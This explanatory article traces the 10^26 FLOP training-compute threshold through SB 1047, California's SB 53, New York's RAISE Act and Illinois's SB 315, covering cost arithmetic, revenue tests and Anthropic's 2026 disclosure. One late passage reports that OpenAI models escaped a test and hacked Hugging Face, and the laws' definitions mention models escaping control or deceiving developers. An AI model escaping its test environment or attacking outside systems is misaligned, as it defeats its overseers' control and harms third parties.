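# The 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

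## What the 10^26 figure measures and how SB 1047 used it

Laws written in California, New York and Illinois set special safety rules for developers of artificial intelligence whose models take more than 10^26 (100 septillion) arithmetic operations to train. This 10^26 FLOP threshold entered American policy through a presidential order in 2023 and reached state legislation through SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. States have kept using it without any act of Congress, while technology companies, the White House and some members of Congress have pushed for a single national standard to replace the state laws.

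Congress can impose one. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on how Congress writes it. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious accidents within 15 days. If the statute were a federal floor, a minimum that leaves states free to be stricter, California could still require a report within three days. If it were a federal ceiling, California could add nothing, and the 15-day deadline would apply everywhere.

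### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step performed by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process.

The count is easy to confuse with a speed because chip makers rate their products in operations per second. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, made this mistake when it described the SB 1047 threshold in operations "per second". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at that speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year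 to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed.

Training compute appealed to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins. They calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and have to do so anyway to budget for chips. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A legislature that wants precautions in place during training, such as protection against theft of the model, therefore needs a measure that is available beforehand. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check the amount of compute without seeing the developer's data or designs.

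The link between the count and danger is looser. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and even Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it only to pick out models for closer examination, which would then determine the safeguards each model needs.

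There is also no standard way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long initial run, because later fine-tuning (further training on additional data) usually adds around 1 percent. The European Union's AI Act instead suggests a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses. Companies had to describe their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Commerce was to define which models counted and update the definition regularly.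 Until it set a definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

So the number began as a placeholder, and Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing it. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called it arbitrary and noted that it was about five times the rumored training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and within reach of the next generation. Heim and Koessler also saw it as a threshold for future models, and as of July 2024 they knew of no model officially reported above it. The EU chose 10^25, which probably covered several models already on the market. According to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press report from September 2024, people who had drafted such thresholds acknowledged that they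 were an imperfect way to separate the best current systems from more powerful successors. That aim explains why the threshold was set above the models of 2023, but it does not establish that danger starts at 10^26. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected on a podcast that curing cancer might take a model of that size.

President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. By then, California's legislature had already used the order's 10^26 FLOP figure in SB 1047.

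### SB 1047's two-part test

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models above 10^26 operations and had an alternative test for covering others. By July the bill also had a cost test. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the compute figure mirrored the one in Biden's order, and suggested that other legislatures could use the bill as a template even if it failed in California.

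The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that met two conditions. The developer had to have trained it with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same wording as the executive order. The developer also had to have reasonably assessed the cost of that computing power at more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training started.

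SB 1047 had a separate test for companies that fine-tuned an existing covered model. If the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and the company counted as its developer.

SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both compute figures by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. If it missed the first deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted. The agency could not change the dollar figures, which would rise only with inflation.

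Before a company trained a model over the threshold, SB 1047 required it to have cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down fully, and a written safety protocol, which it had to publish in redacted form. Before release, the company had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for repeat violations.

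SB 1047 provided that its chapter would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

### How the two tests come apart

Whether the same models meet both conditions depends on the price of computing.

A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second performs 1.44×10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, they cost about $139 million, so at that price any model above the compute threshold is also above the cost threshold. If the hourly price fell, the same computation on the same chip would cost less.

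| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 0.72×10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0×10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 |

At prices above $1.44 an hour, the compute threshold determines which developers are covered. If the price is lower, a developer can exceed 10^26 operations without being covered by the bill, because training may still fall below the cost threshold. The effective compute threshold is 1.44×10^26 operations at $1 an hour and nearly three times the bill's figure at 50 cents.

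A faster chip at the same price has the same effect, and by some estimates a model could already meet the compute test without meeting the cost test in 2024. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) assumed 8×10^14 useful operations per second at $2 an hour, twice the speed used above, and calculated a cost of $69.4 million for 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated about $70 million. At that rate, a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would have cost about $83 million, and the bill would not have covered it. Coverage therefore depended heavily on the training cost as "reasonably assessed by the developer".

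Falling compute prices have the same effect over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run costing $139 million would cost less than $100 million after about a year. The agency could have raised the compute figure in response to new evidence, but lowering it would have achieved little once the cost test was the binding one, because the bill excluded any model trained for less than $100 million, however much computation it used.

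A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed dollar threshold instead limits the law to companies that can afford to comply with it. The bill's supporters made that argument in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, stressing that the duties would fall on an extremely small set of developers and that most startups would have little or nothing new to do. But a fixed dollar amount buys more compute as computing gets cheaper, so the amount of compute needed to trigger the law would rise whether or not the models below the threshold became more dangerous.

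The fine-tuning test left a much wider margin between the cost of reaching the compute threshold and the minimum cost required. Under the first set of assumptions, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, about four times the required $10 million. The hourly price would have had to fall below 48 cents before the cost condition excluded anyone who used that much compute.

### The veto and the replies

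Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the debate centered on whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations behind a model or to evaluate a system's actual risks "regardless of these factors". He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it held even the most basic functions of a large system to stringent standards.

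Newsom was right that a size threshold can miss dangerous small models, as Heim and Koessler concede. But he drew too sharp a contrast between size and risk. SB 1047 used size to determine which developers it covered, but its ban on release depended on an assessment of the particular model's risk. His objection is stronger against the requirements for a shutdown capability, a safety protocol and an annual audit, which depended on size and cost alone. The EU's AI Act lets a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10^25 operations. SB 1047 had no equivalent way to exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless.

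Newsom remained open to state regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. But he said any such approach had to be based on evidence.

Supporters mostly replied that no other law was in place. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a post reproduced in The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*. He wrote that it left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, given Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology. Teri Olle, whose organization had co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom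 had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity to implement responsible guardrails".

### What the governor's experts concluded

The same month, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025, about three months before he signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. The report took no position on any bill. It advised lawmakers to choose a metric that fits the purpose of a rule, such as company size if the aim is to protect startups, or test results if the aim is to prevent misuse of a particular capability.

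The group concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". It accepted their practical advantages, above all that a developer can estimate the figure in advance, but identified several weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, so a fixed number goes out of date. Companies had also begun to get better results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. The count also doesn't measure how widely people use a model. If lawmakers used compute at all, the group thought it might work best as an easy initial filter for companies that may deserve closer scrutiny, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position.

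Bommasani and colleagues found alternative thresholds based on risk evaluations or real-world impact promising, but it was unclear which evaluations to trust, and developers of openly released models may not know how many people use their models. They cautioned against general measures of company size, such as head count, because a small firm can build an influential model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also wanted lawmakers to keep the power to replace the measure itself, as well as update its value. SB 1047 let its agency change the number of operations in the threshold but not switch to a different measure.

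## How California, New York and Illinois came to share a definition

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), kept SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations but replaced the $100 million cost test with a test of company revenue. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition, although New York first passed a bill that used the older cost test.

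### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model must be general-purpose, so a system that only predicts protein structures is not covered, whatever its size. The total includes computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good answers) or other material changes.

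A person or company that has trained such a model, or started to train one, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful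 human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to what it finds, and protects unreleased models from theft. It must summarize its risk assessments in each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of its models.

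SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, so the law's force depends a good deal on what companies promise in their frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

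### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, with a coverage test close to SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" with a computing cost that "exceeds one hundred million dollars". It also counted any model distilled from one of those, if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Distillation means using a larger model, often its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that lawmakers added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a low-cost Chinese model released in January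 2025.

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had "spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on such training, regardless of its revenue.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, after she and legislative leaders agreed to change it through a follow-up law, which New York calls a chapter amendment. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendment's passage as a condition of her approval. In a signing memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature finished passing the amendment on March 11, 2026, and she signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes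 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Summaries from the months in between, such as the one by the law firm A&O Shearman, can mislead because they rest on the December text, much of which New York has since repealed.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole article. Its definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test for a large frontier developer match California's word for word. It dropped the $100 million cost test and the clause on distilled models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

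New York dropped other provisions along with its spending test. The June 2025 text barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final law does not. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law also omits the attorney general's express power to seek court orders against violators and the requirement that companies keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

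The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, but fewer incidents trigger it. In the June text, theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) counted if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law counts theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, unless the incident qualifies on another ground.

Some changes made the law broader. The casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic harm dropped from 100 people to more than 50. The original bill had also limited a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by someone else, partly through a test of whether the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law no longer includes this language.

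MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The bill that passed in June 2025 already lacked both, so their removal was not a concession to California. Matching California's SB 53 fully would have meant restoring the whistleblower protections.

### Illinois's SB 315

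Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act repeats California's definition of a frontier model, including the rule that later fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold. It also uses California's revenue test for a large frontier developer, which is more than $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

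The laws differ slightly on who counts as a frontier developer. California and New York include a company that has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 FLOP. Illinois refers to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, with no mention of intent, so it is less clear whether an Illinois developer is covered from the first day of a training run or only once the count passes the threshold.

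The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirements for a framework and an outside audit start a year later.

### Three firms under the old and new tests

Three hypothetical companies show what changed when lawmakers replaced a spending test with a revenue test. Firms A and B have each spent $150 million on computing to train the same kind of model from scratch. Firm C is richer than either but has trained a smaller model.

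| Firm | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Present laws in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2×10^26 operations, $2 billion revenue | Covered | Covered | Large frontier developer |
| B: 2×10^26 operations, $40 million revenue | Covered | Covered | Frontier developer with lighter duties |
| C: 8×10^25 operations, $5 billion revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Firm B gains most from the change. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have treated it like Firm A, because both firms exceeded the compute and cost limits. Under the current laws, it must publish basic transparency reports and report critical incidents, but it needs no framework and, in Illinois, no audit. It also faces little direct enforcement, since the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. If a company with $500 million in revenue bought Firm B, their combined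 revenue would make it a large frontier developer.

If computing prices halved, an identical training run by Firm A would fall below the old cost tests, but the present laws would still cover it.

Firm C's $5 billion in revenue does not matter until one of its models passes 10^26 operations or, in California and New York, the firm begins training a model it intends to take past that figure. If Firm C used more than 2×10^25 further operations for reinforcement learning on its existing model, the total would exceed 10^26 and the firm would be a large frontier developer in all three states.

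### Is it one standard?

Some lawyers already describe the three states' laws as a national rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard", because companies with advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Both are claiming de facto harmonization, in which rules come to match because jurisdictions copy one another, though no law or treaty requires it.

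The claim is nearly right about who is covered. A company can count its operations and check its revenue once, and the answer will hold in all three states, with minor exceptions. New York, for example, exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

CSIS found that Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 relied on spending alone. They would have covered a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous 12 months. That test might have covered the developer of a cheap but capable model like DeepSeek-R1. Illinois enacted SB 315's test instead, and as of June 2026 Michigan's bill was not close to approval. Massachusetts's S. 2630 copied the 10^26 figure and the $500 million revenue test, but it was also at an early stage. Among the bills CSIS compared,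 only those with the shared definition have become law.

CSIS attributes the wider convergence on frontier AI rules to state lawmakers coordinating their bills and taking advice from many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups. The most demanding proposals failed, while those close to what leading companies already did became law. This suggests that what industry would accept shaped the shared definition as much as any state's own judgment that 10^26 was the right number.

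### What companies have to do

The three laws use almost the same words to require frameworks covering the same ten topics. New York requires slightly more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. The laws differ more in their other provisions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
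|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Disclosure filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

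The deadlines also run from different moments. California's 15 days start when a company discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. All three states require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's act sets the usual deadline at 72 hours, although CSIS gives it as 15 days.

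California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers in both states must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. In California, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Illinois bill, as the state Senate passed it, copied most of California's whistleblower section but left out that rule. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although other New York employment law still applies.

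New York requires filings that California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and every large developer must pay a share of what the law costs to administer. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. Illinois adopted nearly the same system but requires renewal every year, so a company covered by both laws has to keep two sets of filings up to date.

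Illinois's audit requirement is the biggest substantive difference among the three laws. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. According to CSIS, California lawmakers added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage.

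Despite these differences, a company can comply with all three laws at once. It can report incidents to every state within 72 hours, extend whistleblower protections to staff in New York, and use one framework detailed enough for all three. California regulators would then receive incident reports sooner than their own law requires, and they could read the audits published for Illinois. The company would be following the strictest state's rule on each point, but it would still have to file separately with each state and could face separate penalties for the same failure.

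Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a single document meant to meet the requirements of several AI laws. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and kept its voluntary safety policy as a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. The framework is meant to satisfy "various frontier AI laws", but names only California's act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. To cover both, OpenAI included risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

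So a single framework for several jurisdictions is already normal practice, but it does not replace the other duties. OpenAI's document describes how the company detects, investigates and contains incidents, but it sets no reporting deadlines of its own. The company commits to identifying which reports it owes and sending them by the legal deadlines, so it still has to track each state's rules. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, and no one has tested these frameworks against New York or Illinois law.

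### Who can change the rule

Each legislature can change only its own state's definition. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, New York and Illinois would stay at 10^26 until they passed amendments. Officials in all three states can recommend changes, but none of the laws requires them to consult the other states or keep the definitions aligned. California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes.

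The duties can diverge more easily. New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, with power to write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California and Illinois gave their emergency agencies no such general power. New York could therefore, without a legislative vote, require large developers to submit detailed follow-up reports after an incident, a duty they would not have in the other two states.

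The states also differ in how far they would accept compliance with a federal standard instead of their own. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, and only if state officials decide that the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. In Illinois, a company could comply with the whole act by meeting a federal standard, to the extent that it meets that standard. The standard would also have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, which neither California nor New York demands.

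## Which models the threshold covers in 2026

The laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on each developer to calculate how much computing power it used to train its models. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable models available.

### Counting one model's operations

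A common estimate of the number of operations in the main training run is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters are counted in the formula.

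Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 operations

The total of 9.6×10^25 operations is 4 percent below the threshold. Later training also counts, so if the developer uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

When a model is this close to the threshold, the counting method can decide whether the law covers it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates trial answers and is then trained on them. Generating takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training takes about six. With 1.5 trillion tokens of trial answers, counting only the training would bring the total to 9.96×10^25, just under the threshold. Including the generation would bring it to 1.008×10^26, just over it. The most natural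 reading of the statute includes both, but the statute gives no formula.

The definition also does not mention computation spent on a different model. If a developer used a very large model to write the training data for a small one, the large model's training would probably not count toward the small one's total. New York's original bill had a clause for such distilled models, but lawmakers later removed it.

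### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that people tended to overestimate the computation behind Claude. Most of the models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10^26 operations, and many had used far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong that quotes McCandlish's post, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It is therefore close to the total that counts under SB 53.

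McCandlish said that a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone could miss highly capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53.

As an example, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked the site. Mission Local reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which may be a different explanation from McCandlish's. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury.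 The developer must also report a model that deceives it in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that damaged only computer systems could fall outside both provisions however much computation had gone into the model, so lowering the 10^26 threshold might not have been enough to make OpenAI report it. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so his account of the OpenAI models presumably relies on information from elsewhere.

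### What a company owes for its smaller models

Training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but it does not bring the company's other models under the law. An earlier version of SB 53 covered more models, but according to the California State Assembly, an amendment excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Nearly every duty in the enacted text (LegiScan, *Bill Text*) concerns frontier models.

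| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | New or substantially modified frontier models |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers | Their frontier models |
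| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

Suppose a large company trained its flagship with 3×10^26 operations and a year later releases a better model trained with 8×10^25. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report and risk assessments for the flagship but not for the better model. If the better model escapes the company's control, the company does not have to report the incident under SB 53, even if someone is hurt. A company that has trained only the 8×10^25 model is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law, whatever its revenue. New York and Illinois also tie their required frameworks to frontier models.

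SB 53 therefore does not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so Anthropic largely decides for itself what to disclose about their risks.

### Who knows the figure

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its FLOP count. A company that puts its total at 9.6×10^25, just under the threshold, doesn't have to show anyone the calculation. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively, but he thought the issue mattered more.

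Outsiders estimate compute from a company's chips, prices and model speeds, and their estimates conflict. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that analysts put only a few models above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3 as the first. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. A gap that large is hard to believe, since 10^26 FLOP is only about five times the rumored training compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

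Even careful estimates of training compute can be well off. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread started by backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26 and that Anthropic might have used half as many chips as he had thought. He still expects Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models to be above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Numerical precision may explain part of his error. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so the same chips can produce very different totals in the same time. SB 53 counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

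### Why the line drifts

As computing gets cheaper, more models are trained with over 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by early 2027 and warned that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. Better training methods reduce coverage, because a new model can match an older frontier model while staying below the threshold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation developers needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. Old and new models are hard to compare because most benchmarks are useful for only a few years before models score close to the maximum. To compare them, the paper uses models that had taken several tests to link the tests together, and places every model's ability and every test's difficulty on one scale.

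At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach in one year would take about 1.7×10^25 the next and 2.8×10^24 the year after. Matching a model that was at the threshold when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2×10^25 operations in December 2026.

This is an average over many models and tests, and it doesn't show that any particular company could build such a model with that much compute. Companies keep many of their improvements secret. Benchmark scores also measure general ability, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as helping to make a biological weapon, may fall faster or slower. The estimate also depends on the same outside guesses about compute that Anthropic has questioned. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models by more than for older ones, the true gain in efficiency is larger than sixfold.

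Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations to train and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If he is right, a model of the same ability would now need about 10^26 operations, right at the laws' threshold. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into training methods, even if training runs do not grow much.

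A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier while missing efficient new models that are.

### Lowering the number

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it wrote mainly for the federal government. The framework would place duties on developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

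The financial condition matters more at 10^25 operations because a well-funded startup can afford a training run of that size, which costs about $14 million at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, compared with a median of 81 above 10^26. Both projections relied on outside estimates of compute, so they may be too high if other companies' models have also used less compute than outsiders thought.

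Anthropic's test would also change which companies have duties. Firm C in the earlier example had $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 8×10^25 operations. None of the three state laws covers it, but Anthropic's proposal would if enough of its revenue came from AI or it spent enough on research. Firm B had $40 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations. It has light duties now and would have none under the proposal unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The spending condition is meant to cover companies that have raised a lot of money but do not yet sell much.

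According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks a 10^25 threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, a claim outsiders can't check. The proposal would bring many more Claude models under regulation, though Anthropic already publishes much of what it would require.

If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress. After that, models as capable as those at the new threshold today would again fall below it. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

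### Testing capabilities instead

A capability threshold would address the efficiency problem directly by covering any model that could, for example, find and exploit serious software flaws, however little compute was used to train it. But test results would come too late for a developer to know its duties before training, and lawmakers would have to choose the tests and passing scores. Heim and Koessler, who favor a compute threshold as a first filter, want regulators to update it as technology and markets change. If it is set too high, efficient models will not be sent on for testing.

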